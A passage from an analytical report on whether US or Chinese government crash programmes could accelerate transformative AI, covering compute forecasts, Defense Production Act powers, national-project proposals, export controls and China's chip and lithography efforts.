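Hadshar compared Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of past predictions, implied that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years. These forecasters also expected the price of computing to fall more slowly. Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model and calculated the chance that developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI:

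| By | With Cotra's assumptions | With the superforecasters' assumptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 26 points |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 18 points |

Spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input Hadshar compared. Some of the superforecasters' numbers were too low almost immediately. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that costs had already passed that in 2023.

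Tom Davidson's compute-centred model, which he described for Open Philanthropy in 2023, estimates how long it would take to get from AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI able to do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. In the model, investors spend more as they see AI become useful, and the extra money produces better AI. The median gap is three years.

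A government could start this process earlier, before investors notice, and could spend more once AI can do 20% of tasks. A 25-fold increase in compute covers about a third of Davidson's gap, counted in factors of ten. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, that increase saves 1.2 years, as before. If AI is already speeding up research by then, effective compute grows faster and the same increase saves less time.

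*GATE* calculates how much investment would be best for the economy, rather than how much governments or companies are likely to spend. Its answer is $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls this dubious, partly because the model doesn't properly account for the time it takes to build things.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes governments gradually taking over AI development. In it, China nationalises much of its AI research in 2026 and sends most of its new chips to one site. The American government first tightens security at the leading company and works more closely with it. In one of the two endings, the government uses emergency powers to give that company most of its rivals' computing power, raising the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

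That is a 2.5-fold increase. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the increase would bring compute forward by about seven months and capability by about four. It also comes after AI systems in the story have taken over nearly all the research, so it affects who leads more than when powerful AI arrives.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed their dates, mainly in response to how fast AI was improving rather than to what governments might do. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his date to roughly 2030. That December the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier by more than a year.

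In *Situational Awareness*, chapter IV, "The Project", Aschenbrenner expects the American government to start a national AI project within a few years. He points out that when COVID-19 arrived, Congress approved emergency spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks. That is more than ten times the spending ceiling in Cotra's model, so a frightened government might go far beyond it.

### Who should change their forecast most

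If transformative AI is already expected by 2028, a crash programme would change its arrival date by only a few months. A forecast that short probably depends on private compute and algorithms continuing to improve very fast, which leaves little time to gain. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would have to reach agreements with companies, move chips and test its methods before its main run could start. It might even delay AI by interrupting companies that were already close. A gain of a few months could still affect who gets there first, since a short lead matters a lot when progress is this fast.

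A crash programme would change forecasts most for people who expect transformative AI in the 2030s because they think private spending will slow down. If compute is the main thing missing and suppliers can provide it, a government could bring the date forward by several years. But if the programme's training run failed to produce transformative AI, that would be evidence against it arriving in the next few years, because the programme would already have tried the amounts of compute that the market was going to reach in that time.

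A programme would do much less to shorten very long forecasts. Many people who hold them think AI needs new ideas, which a larger training run may not provide. Others think it needs far more compute than any country will pay for, so reaching the spending limit early wouldn't help much. Faster progress on chips and algorithms would shorten these forecasts more, but would take decades of sustained spending.

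## How the United States could direct private computing capacity

An American crash programme would have to run mostly on hardware that companies own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the Epoch AI study of large clusters, found that companies' share of the computing power in its database rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The Department of Energy's fastest machine, El Capitan, then had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan's computing power is about 3% of what Colossus 2 has now.

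The government therefore needs some way to influence what companies build and who uses it. The options range from faster permits, which leave companies in full control, to a merged national project, which would take most of that control away. Stronger measures could give the government more compute, but they are harder to carry out legally and more likely to deter the investors who pay for the chips.

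### Permits and federal land

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* still lists it among the administration's main AI policies. The order covers projects that have at least $500 million committed by their sponsor or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Agencies can shorten environmental reviews for these projects and offer them federal land. The Department of Energy soon named four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres and power plants.

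This helps only where a federal permit is delaying a project. Most data centres are on private land, where state and local authorities decide on zoning, and utilities decide on grid connections.

The government has more influence over sites on federal land because it can set conditions in the lease. It could, for example, reserve some of a site's chips for government use in an emergency. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure set other conditions, such as requiring developers on federal land to bring new clean power. Trump revoked that order when he signed his own.

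### Purchase contracts

The government can also buy compute as an ordinary customer, with whatever rights it negotiates. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The four contracts total at most $800 million, about 0.3% of one year of Apollo-sized spending, and mostly pay for the use of AI models rather than chips.

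A contract to reserve a large block of chips for several years would do more. A developer could borrow against it to build a new site, as cloud companies do with long contracts from AI labs. But federal agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, so the developer would be relying on future budgets. Congress can make exceptions, as it does for some warships and aircraft.

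### Loans and equity stakes

Loans are useful for power plants and factories that private lenders consider risky. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation, an electricity company, $1 billion to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The loan speeds up the supply of electricity but gives the government no say over how Microsoft uses it.

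Owning shares doesn't necessarily give the government control either. In August 2025 it turned $8.9 billion of grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It got more control over US Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in return for a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

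A golden share in an AI company could give the government a say over the sale of its chips or the location of its data centres. But US Steel accepted a golden share because it needed approval for its sale, and an AI company with plenty of private money has less reason to agree. That would change in a market crash, when the government might be the only investor left. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for AI investment, then withdrew the idea after a backlash. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout.

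### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. An order under the act can be rated DO, which puts it ahead of ordinary orders, or DX, which puts it ahead of DO orders as well. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programmes of the highest importance, such as the Trident nuclear missile. Companies generally have to accept rated orders and must pass the rating on to their own suppliers.

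A priority rating moves the government's order ahead of other customers' orders, but the government still has to pay, and the other customers have to wait. During the pandemic, vaccine makers had priority ratings, and in December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics ran short of a drug for thyroid eye disease because its contract manufacturer had to make vaccines instead. If the Pentagon gave a national AI project a DX rating, cloud companies and other AI developers would face similar delays.

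A priority rating under the Defense Production Act would affect who gets finished chips more than how many are made. Nvidia is an American company and would have to fill the government's order first. But the government couldn't order TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea to make more chips for Nvidia, because they are outside the act's reach. A rating would work better for American-made turbines and grid equipment. It would also lose its value if officials used it too freely, since orders with the highest rating, DX, have no priority over one another.

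The act also covers allocation, which comes closer to directing compute. Under the regulations, officials can order a "set-aside", which makes a company reserve part of its capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. For example, a cloud company might have to keep a fifth of its chips available. The government has hardly used allocation since the Cold War, apart from limits on exporting masks and gloves in 2020, and never for computing.

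The Defense Production Act doesn't let the president seize data centres, because its requisition power lapsed in 1953. Another law allows the president to take over a factory that refuses military orders when the country is at war or close to it, though a data centre may not count as a factory. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Even if a seizure were lawful, the government would have to pay fair compensation, so this wouldn't be a cheap way to get chips.

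The act's first use on AI was milder. In October 2023, Biden used its information-gathering powers to make companies report training runs above 1e26 FLOP. Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. The company didn't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. If Anthropic didn't agree, Hegseth threatened to either invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep it out of defence work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that one threat treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

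Anthropic refused. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand while it considered the case.

Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court ruled on whether it would have worked. The government would have had a difficult case, because a company can reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without those limits. An order for computing time would be easier to defend, because cloud companies already rent out chips. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether the government could get compute under the act,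 but it shows that a defence secretary was willing to threaten an AI company with it.

### Proposals for a national project

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will go well beyond priority orders and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't think this requires formal nationalisation. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Private companies would develop civilian uses later.

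The Defense Production Act could help with the merger, because it lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. It can't supply the trillions of dollars needed, so Congress is the larger obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of 100 Senate seats, and that many of them have promised investigations of AI companies. From January, a project of this size would need a Republican president and a Democratic Congress to agree. Ordinary spending bills also need 60 Senate votes in practice.

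Aschenbrenner thinks a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities would change minds in Washington, but he concedes that the government would probably start late and clumsily. It did so in 1939, when its uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, believed that the government's slowness delayed the atomic project by at least a year.

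The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China, made the best-known official proposal. In November 2024 its top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would direct the defence secretary to assign a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

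Those two measures address real obstacles, since companies need long commitments and the project would need a place in the queue. But Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships without giving specific investment strategies. A rating for the whole "ecosystem" would also leave unclear which AI orders come first.

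Critics also attacked the evidence, which the Obsolete Newsletter called "threadbare". *Questions unasked and unanswered*, in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report, and suggests that someone inserted the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation by arguing that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is an argument for staying ahead, but it doesn't establish that a national project was necessary, because companies were already ahead without one.

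Congress never created the programme. The Commission's 2026 report makes 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The summary doesn't mention a Manhattan-style project, though it doesn't describe every recommendation. The Commission recommends security checks on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before they are used for sensitive purposes. It also wants companies that sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't take capacity that the United States needs in leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging.

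The certification rule would direct compute only modestly. It would put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, but the government wouldn't choose among the American buyers or send chips to a state project.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, focuses on what a national project would need to succeed. They interviewed AI researchers, data-centre builders and people with experience in intelligence and special operations. They concluded that an attack costing tens of thousands of dollars could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for months, and that many vital components come from China. They argue that builders must plan for security from the start because it is very hard to add later.

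If they are right, a project can't be both fast and secure. Pooling companies' existing chips is the quickest way to get a very large training run, but those chips are in buildings that weren't designed to withstand a hostile state. New secure sites would take one to three years to build, and by then the market would have erased much of the lead that pooling could provide.

### What the government has started

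The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the largest government AI programme that people compare to the Manhattan Project. The White House describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories to solve scientific problems with AI. Within a month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed agreements to take part. The department's fusion laboratory at Princeton, for example, is building a computer model of its main experiment and a system called STELLAR-AI to speed up simulations.

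The Department of Energy announced about $320 million for the mission in December 2025 and another $293 million in March 2026. The two sums total about 0.002% of GDP, or 1/200 of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Critics complain that some of the money replaces research funding the administration had already cut, and that scientists had only six weeks to write proposals.

Companies supply much of the computing. In several of the department's new partnerships, they provide machines and capital, the laboratories host them, and both sides share the computing time. Oak Ridge planned to install an AI cluster called Lux in 2026 and a larger system, Discovery, in 2028. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, arranged with Nvidia and Oracle to host two machines with 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. If one training run used all of them for 100 days at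 40% of peak speed, it would reach

250,000 × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7e27 FLOP

That is about three times the compute used to train Grok 4, but less than 1% of the 2e29 FLOP that Berg and Ho proposed. Using the machines this way would also take them away from the scientists they are meant for.

The Super Intelligence Force, despite its name, is an oversight task force. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force planned to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). It began by telling AI labs to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super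 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day clock runs out in early 2027.

None of these tasks involves buying or pooling chips, and the administration has announced no budget for doing so. The Force grew out of an executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies on 29 September. At the launch, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In December, the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

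The Justice Department's own task force deals with the Force and coordinates prosecutions. The task force's aims include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

None of these is a crash programme when judged by Berg and Ho's three features. The table includes Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025, because its spending comes closest to that of a crash programme.

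| Programme | Who started it | Does it pool private compute? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Government | Only some shared machines | About $0.6 billion announced, 0.002% of GDP |
| Super Intelligence Force | Government | No | No announced budget for chips |
| Pentagon AI contracts, 2025 | Government | No | Up to $0.8 billion, 0.003% of GDP |
| Stargate | Companies | Among its partners | $500 billion planned over four years, about 0.4% of GDP a year |
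| The Commission's 2024 proposal | Government, if Congress had agreed | Not specified | No figure |

### One project or several

The government could merge the leading developers or support several that compete. Merging would give one team several times the compute of any single company, but it would speed up AI less than that suggests, because the companies would have to negotiate terms and hundreds of researchers would need security clearances. Investors might also hold back. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion this year. If fear of a takeover cut that by a tenth, the loss would offset nearly a third of an Apollo-sized budget.

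A single project would also lose the pressure that rivals put on each other. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because some scientists thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories then competed on designs for decades, although both worked for the same government.

Security is a better argument for merging. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company can hold out against a determined Chinese effort to steal its models, and that only the government can provide the vetting, surveillance and physical protection needed. Guarding one organisation is easier than guarding five. But the Manhattan Project had all three protections, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A single project would also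 put every developer's best methods in one place, so one spy could steal them all. The government could impose strict security on each company without merging them, although it would have to protect more sites.

Merging developers into one project could improve safety because competitors may cut corners to avoid falling behind. A single project could delay a training run for three months without worrying that another American company would overtake it. More developers also means more chances for a serious accident. If each of five developers independently has a 5% risk of causing one, the chance of at least one accident is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). A merged project would then be safer unless its own risk were more than about 4.5 times that of each developer. Its risk might be that high if secrecy kept out external evaluators or if a president demanded quick results. The calculation ignores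 what developers learn from one another's mistakes, and the help that a careful developer's AI could give in containing a dangerous one.

The government could also reduce the pressure to race without a merger, by making all developers follow the same rules. The September accord is a small step in that direction, but it is voluntary. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up when AI is changing every week. His worry is reasonable for rules that take years to write, but a government able to run the whole project should also be able to order several companies to pause.

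The most serious objection to merging is that it concentrates power. Aschenbrenner counters that a private chief executive with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the government. Like Gibbons, he thinks a president faces checks that a chief executive doesn't. But those checks developed when a president needed many people's cooperation to use force, and AI that could do their work might remove that need.

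The Anthropic dispute offers some evidence for both sides. Because Anthropic was an independent company, it could refuse Hegseth's terms and ask a court to protect it. In a merged project, the same objection would have come from an employee or a contractor, whom the government could replace. But Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent the Pentagon from getting a model, because it could turn to a competitor, and it had an agreement with OpenAI within hours.

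In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thought that centralising Western AGI development would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were much less sure how it would affect security and racing. Their conclusion seems right, particularly because the government could get many of the benefits with weaker measures.

If the government pooled compute, it could still divide it between two competing teams, as it did with the weapons laboratories. Each team would be about five months behind a single merged one in training compute, but the second team could check the first one's results, and researchers who objected to how one team was run could move to the other.

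## China's state drive for chips and data centres

An American crash programme would have to take chips from companies already using them. China's government has more power over its companies, but they have far fewer good chips, because the United States and its allies restrict what they can buy. Electricity is much less of a problem. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than twenty times what a single cluster for Berg and Ho's training run would need. Most of it was solar and wind, which produce less than their rated power on average, but it is still a lot of electricity. China also builds data centres quickly. Its government has therefore put most of its effort into getting chips and learning to make them without foreign machines.

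### What the United States restricts

American export controls cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 aim to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and make its own. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls on chipmaking. The additions include high-bandwidth memory, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

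The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories and packaging companies should check their customers, after TSMC had made processors that ended up at Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

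US policy on selling chips to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed sales again. In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, the January 2026 rule limits sales to China to half the quantity sold to US customers and bars sales that would reduce the supply available to those customers. A US laboratory also has to test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff.

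Licensing records that a House committee released in November show that the US approved nearly 879,000 chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Together, those chips have close to 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Demand was much higher, as Alibaba alone asked for about 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

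Few of these chips have reached China. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China also requires import licences, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies must keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

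The figure of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, and much less in the quarter before. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for about 100,000. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the waiting chips as sold, or the figure is too high.

### Closing the overseas route

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to stop this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number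 of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could do about 5e24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. The limit applies to linked data centres combined, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a run between them. It could rent small amounts of compute at unconnected sites, which would be useful for experiments or answering users' questions, but not for a frontier training run.

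The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Data centres that serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so ByteDance, for example, could keep using foreign chips to choose what people see on TikTok.

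The rule now also requires a licence when foreign factories make chips that Chinese companies have designed. Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips. BIS will consider licences case by case, so the effect depends on how many it grants. But after so many reversals in two years, Chinese planners can't count on American chips even when Washington allows them.

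### The chip funds

China's main tool for building its own chip industry is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers with money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state companies.

| Phase | Started | Registered capital |
|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan |
| II | October 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan |
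| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The fund's three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or $95 billion. TSMC planned to invest more than half that amount in 2026. If the third phase spent all its money within five years, it would cost about 0.05% of China's GDP a year, an eighth of the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. Local governments, state banks and chipmakers contribute much more than the fund, and Chinese factories bought about $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country's.

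Some of the money has gone to waste. Wuhan Hongxin, which local officials backed, announced a 128-billion-yuan factory, hired a former TSMC executive to run it, and collapsed in 2021 without making a commercial chip. Prosecutors have pursued several managers of the Big Fund for corruption. But the fund helped to build SMIC, the country's leading maker of processors, and China's two large memory companies. SMIC now makes Huawei's AI chips, which is more than most outsiders expected when the export controls began.

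### Directed purchasing

New chipmakers need customers willing to buy an inferior product while it improves, and China's government can provide such customers. In 2025, regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. The limits on H200 imports serve the same purpose.

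Huawei is funding Chinese companies that make lithography machines for chipmaking and pushing SMIC to use them, according to the Financial Times, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

Keeping out Nvidia's H200 chips slows China's AI development now. Companies that could have trained on H200s have to use slower chips with less mature software. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia. A government that wanted the most capable AI by 2028 would let in the waiting H200s. Keeping them out makes more sense if the government expects to need its own chip industry for decades.

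### The computing network and cheap power

In 2022 China approved a plan called "East Data, West Computing", which puts data centres in inland provinces with spare land and electricity and connects them to the coastal cities. Direct investment in the plan's eight national hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, by June 2024, according to the state planning agency. One target set in December 2023 was for the hubs to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

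The network lets users in one province run jobs on machines in another. That could help fill underused data centres. Local governments built many AI data centres in 2023 and 2024 without knowing who would use them, and Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. But the network doesn't turn scattered chips of different makes into a cluster that could train a frontier model.

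Provinces also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, to about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. American industry pays about 9 cents. The subsidy partly makes up for less efficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of its Ascend processors, uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as a comparable Nvidia system, so its power bill per operation would still be

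2.3 × 5.6 / 9 ≈ 1.4 times the American one

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, with or without the subsidy. A gigawatt used all year costs about $490 million at the subsidised price, while the servers it runs typically cost $44 billion. Cheap power makes Chinese chips easier to sell but doesn't increase the number produced.

### The five-year plan

China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced materials and a few other fields. The plan mainly sets priorities, and ministries, provinces, banks and the chip funds supply the money.

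For AI itself, the government emphasises use. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but none for the size of a training run. This fits the view of Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

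### The lithography project

China is running something much closer to a crash programme to build its own EUV machine. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To draw the finest lines, they have to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

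*How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a December 2025 Reuters investigation by Fanny Potkin, reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. Its sources were people involved in the project, who spoke anonymously and gave it the nickname. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when the article was published.

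The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. State media have named Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of President Xi Jinping, as head of the wider chip strategy. The team includes former ASML engineers who work under false names. China's drive to recruit chip experts, begun in 2019, offered signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from old machines while cameras film their desks. Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another, as the Manhattan Project did with most of its workers.

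The effort also resembles the Manhattan Project because it has one testable goal and a government that wants the result whatever it costs. Its budget isn't public, so nobody can compare the two projects' spending. It may be pursuing parallel routes as well. UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, a Taiwanese report, describes two ways Chinese companies are trying to produce EUV light. One fires a laser at droplets of tin, as ASML does, and the other uses a laser to trigger an electrical discharge.

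The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The hardest part is the optics, because EUV light needs extremely precise mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes these for ASML, and they can take months to produce. The prototype also depends on parts from old ASML machines and on restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Salvaged parts may be enough for one machine, but a chip industry would need dozens of machines and a supply of spare parts.

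ASML built a prototype EUV machine in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that ASML's early machines had about 11 watts in 2012, and ASML didn't reach 250 watts, enough for commercial production, until 2018 or 2019. At that pace Langdao would reach 250 watts around 2033. This estimate is generous, since Langdao seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML's figure counts only what is left after mirrors have collected it.

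Langdao expects to sell its source in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Langdao's announcement may well serve that purpose, but the Shenzhen project is harder to dismiss as publicity because it was secret.

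China is closer to making its own DUV machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that production of the more advanced immersion type has begun. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The leading Chinese machine also uses Zeiss lenses, according to Stanciuc.

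Potkin's sources say the controls have slowed China for years and limited Huawei's output. ASML's finance chief argues that a stricter law now before Congress, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own tools (The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*). ASML has an interest in saying so, but both claims can be true, because controls reduce the number of chips China has this decade and give it a stronger reason to replace foreign machines in the next.

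### How much compute China has

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so the range is 160,000 to 640,000 H100-equivalents. Companies worldwide sold roughly 12 million H100-equivalents that year, so Huawei's share would be between 1% and 5%. The higher estimate relies on processors that TSMC had already made and on memory that Huawei had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, so it overstates what China could make alone.

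China's industry ministry reported 788 exaflop/s of AI computing in June 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as the ministry's figures normally are, it equals about 790,000 H100s. The United States then had roughly 7.5 million H100-equivalents, over nine times as many. The gap is smaller in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers, where China has 15% of the computing power and the United States has 75%, but the database covers only a fraction of the world's machines.

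If China's stock has doubled every year since, it will be about 2.2 million by the end of 2026, compared with 24 to 36 million in the United States, or 11 to 16 times as many.

China would therefore gain a lot from consolidation but still have less compute than the United States. Pooling every AI chip in the country would give it only slightly more than the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the difference in compute. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers can learn from American models and published research, and until now they could rent chips abroad.

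| Instrument | What it could add | When it could change the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the H200s held in Hong Kong | Up to 600,000 H100-equivalents | Within months |
| Computing network and cheap power | Better use of existing chips | Within a year, but only modestly |
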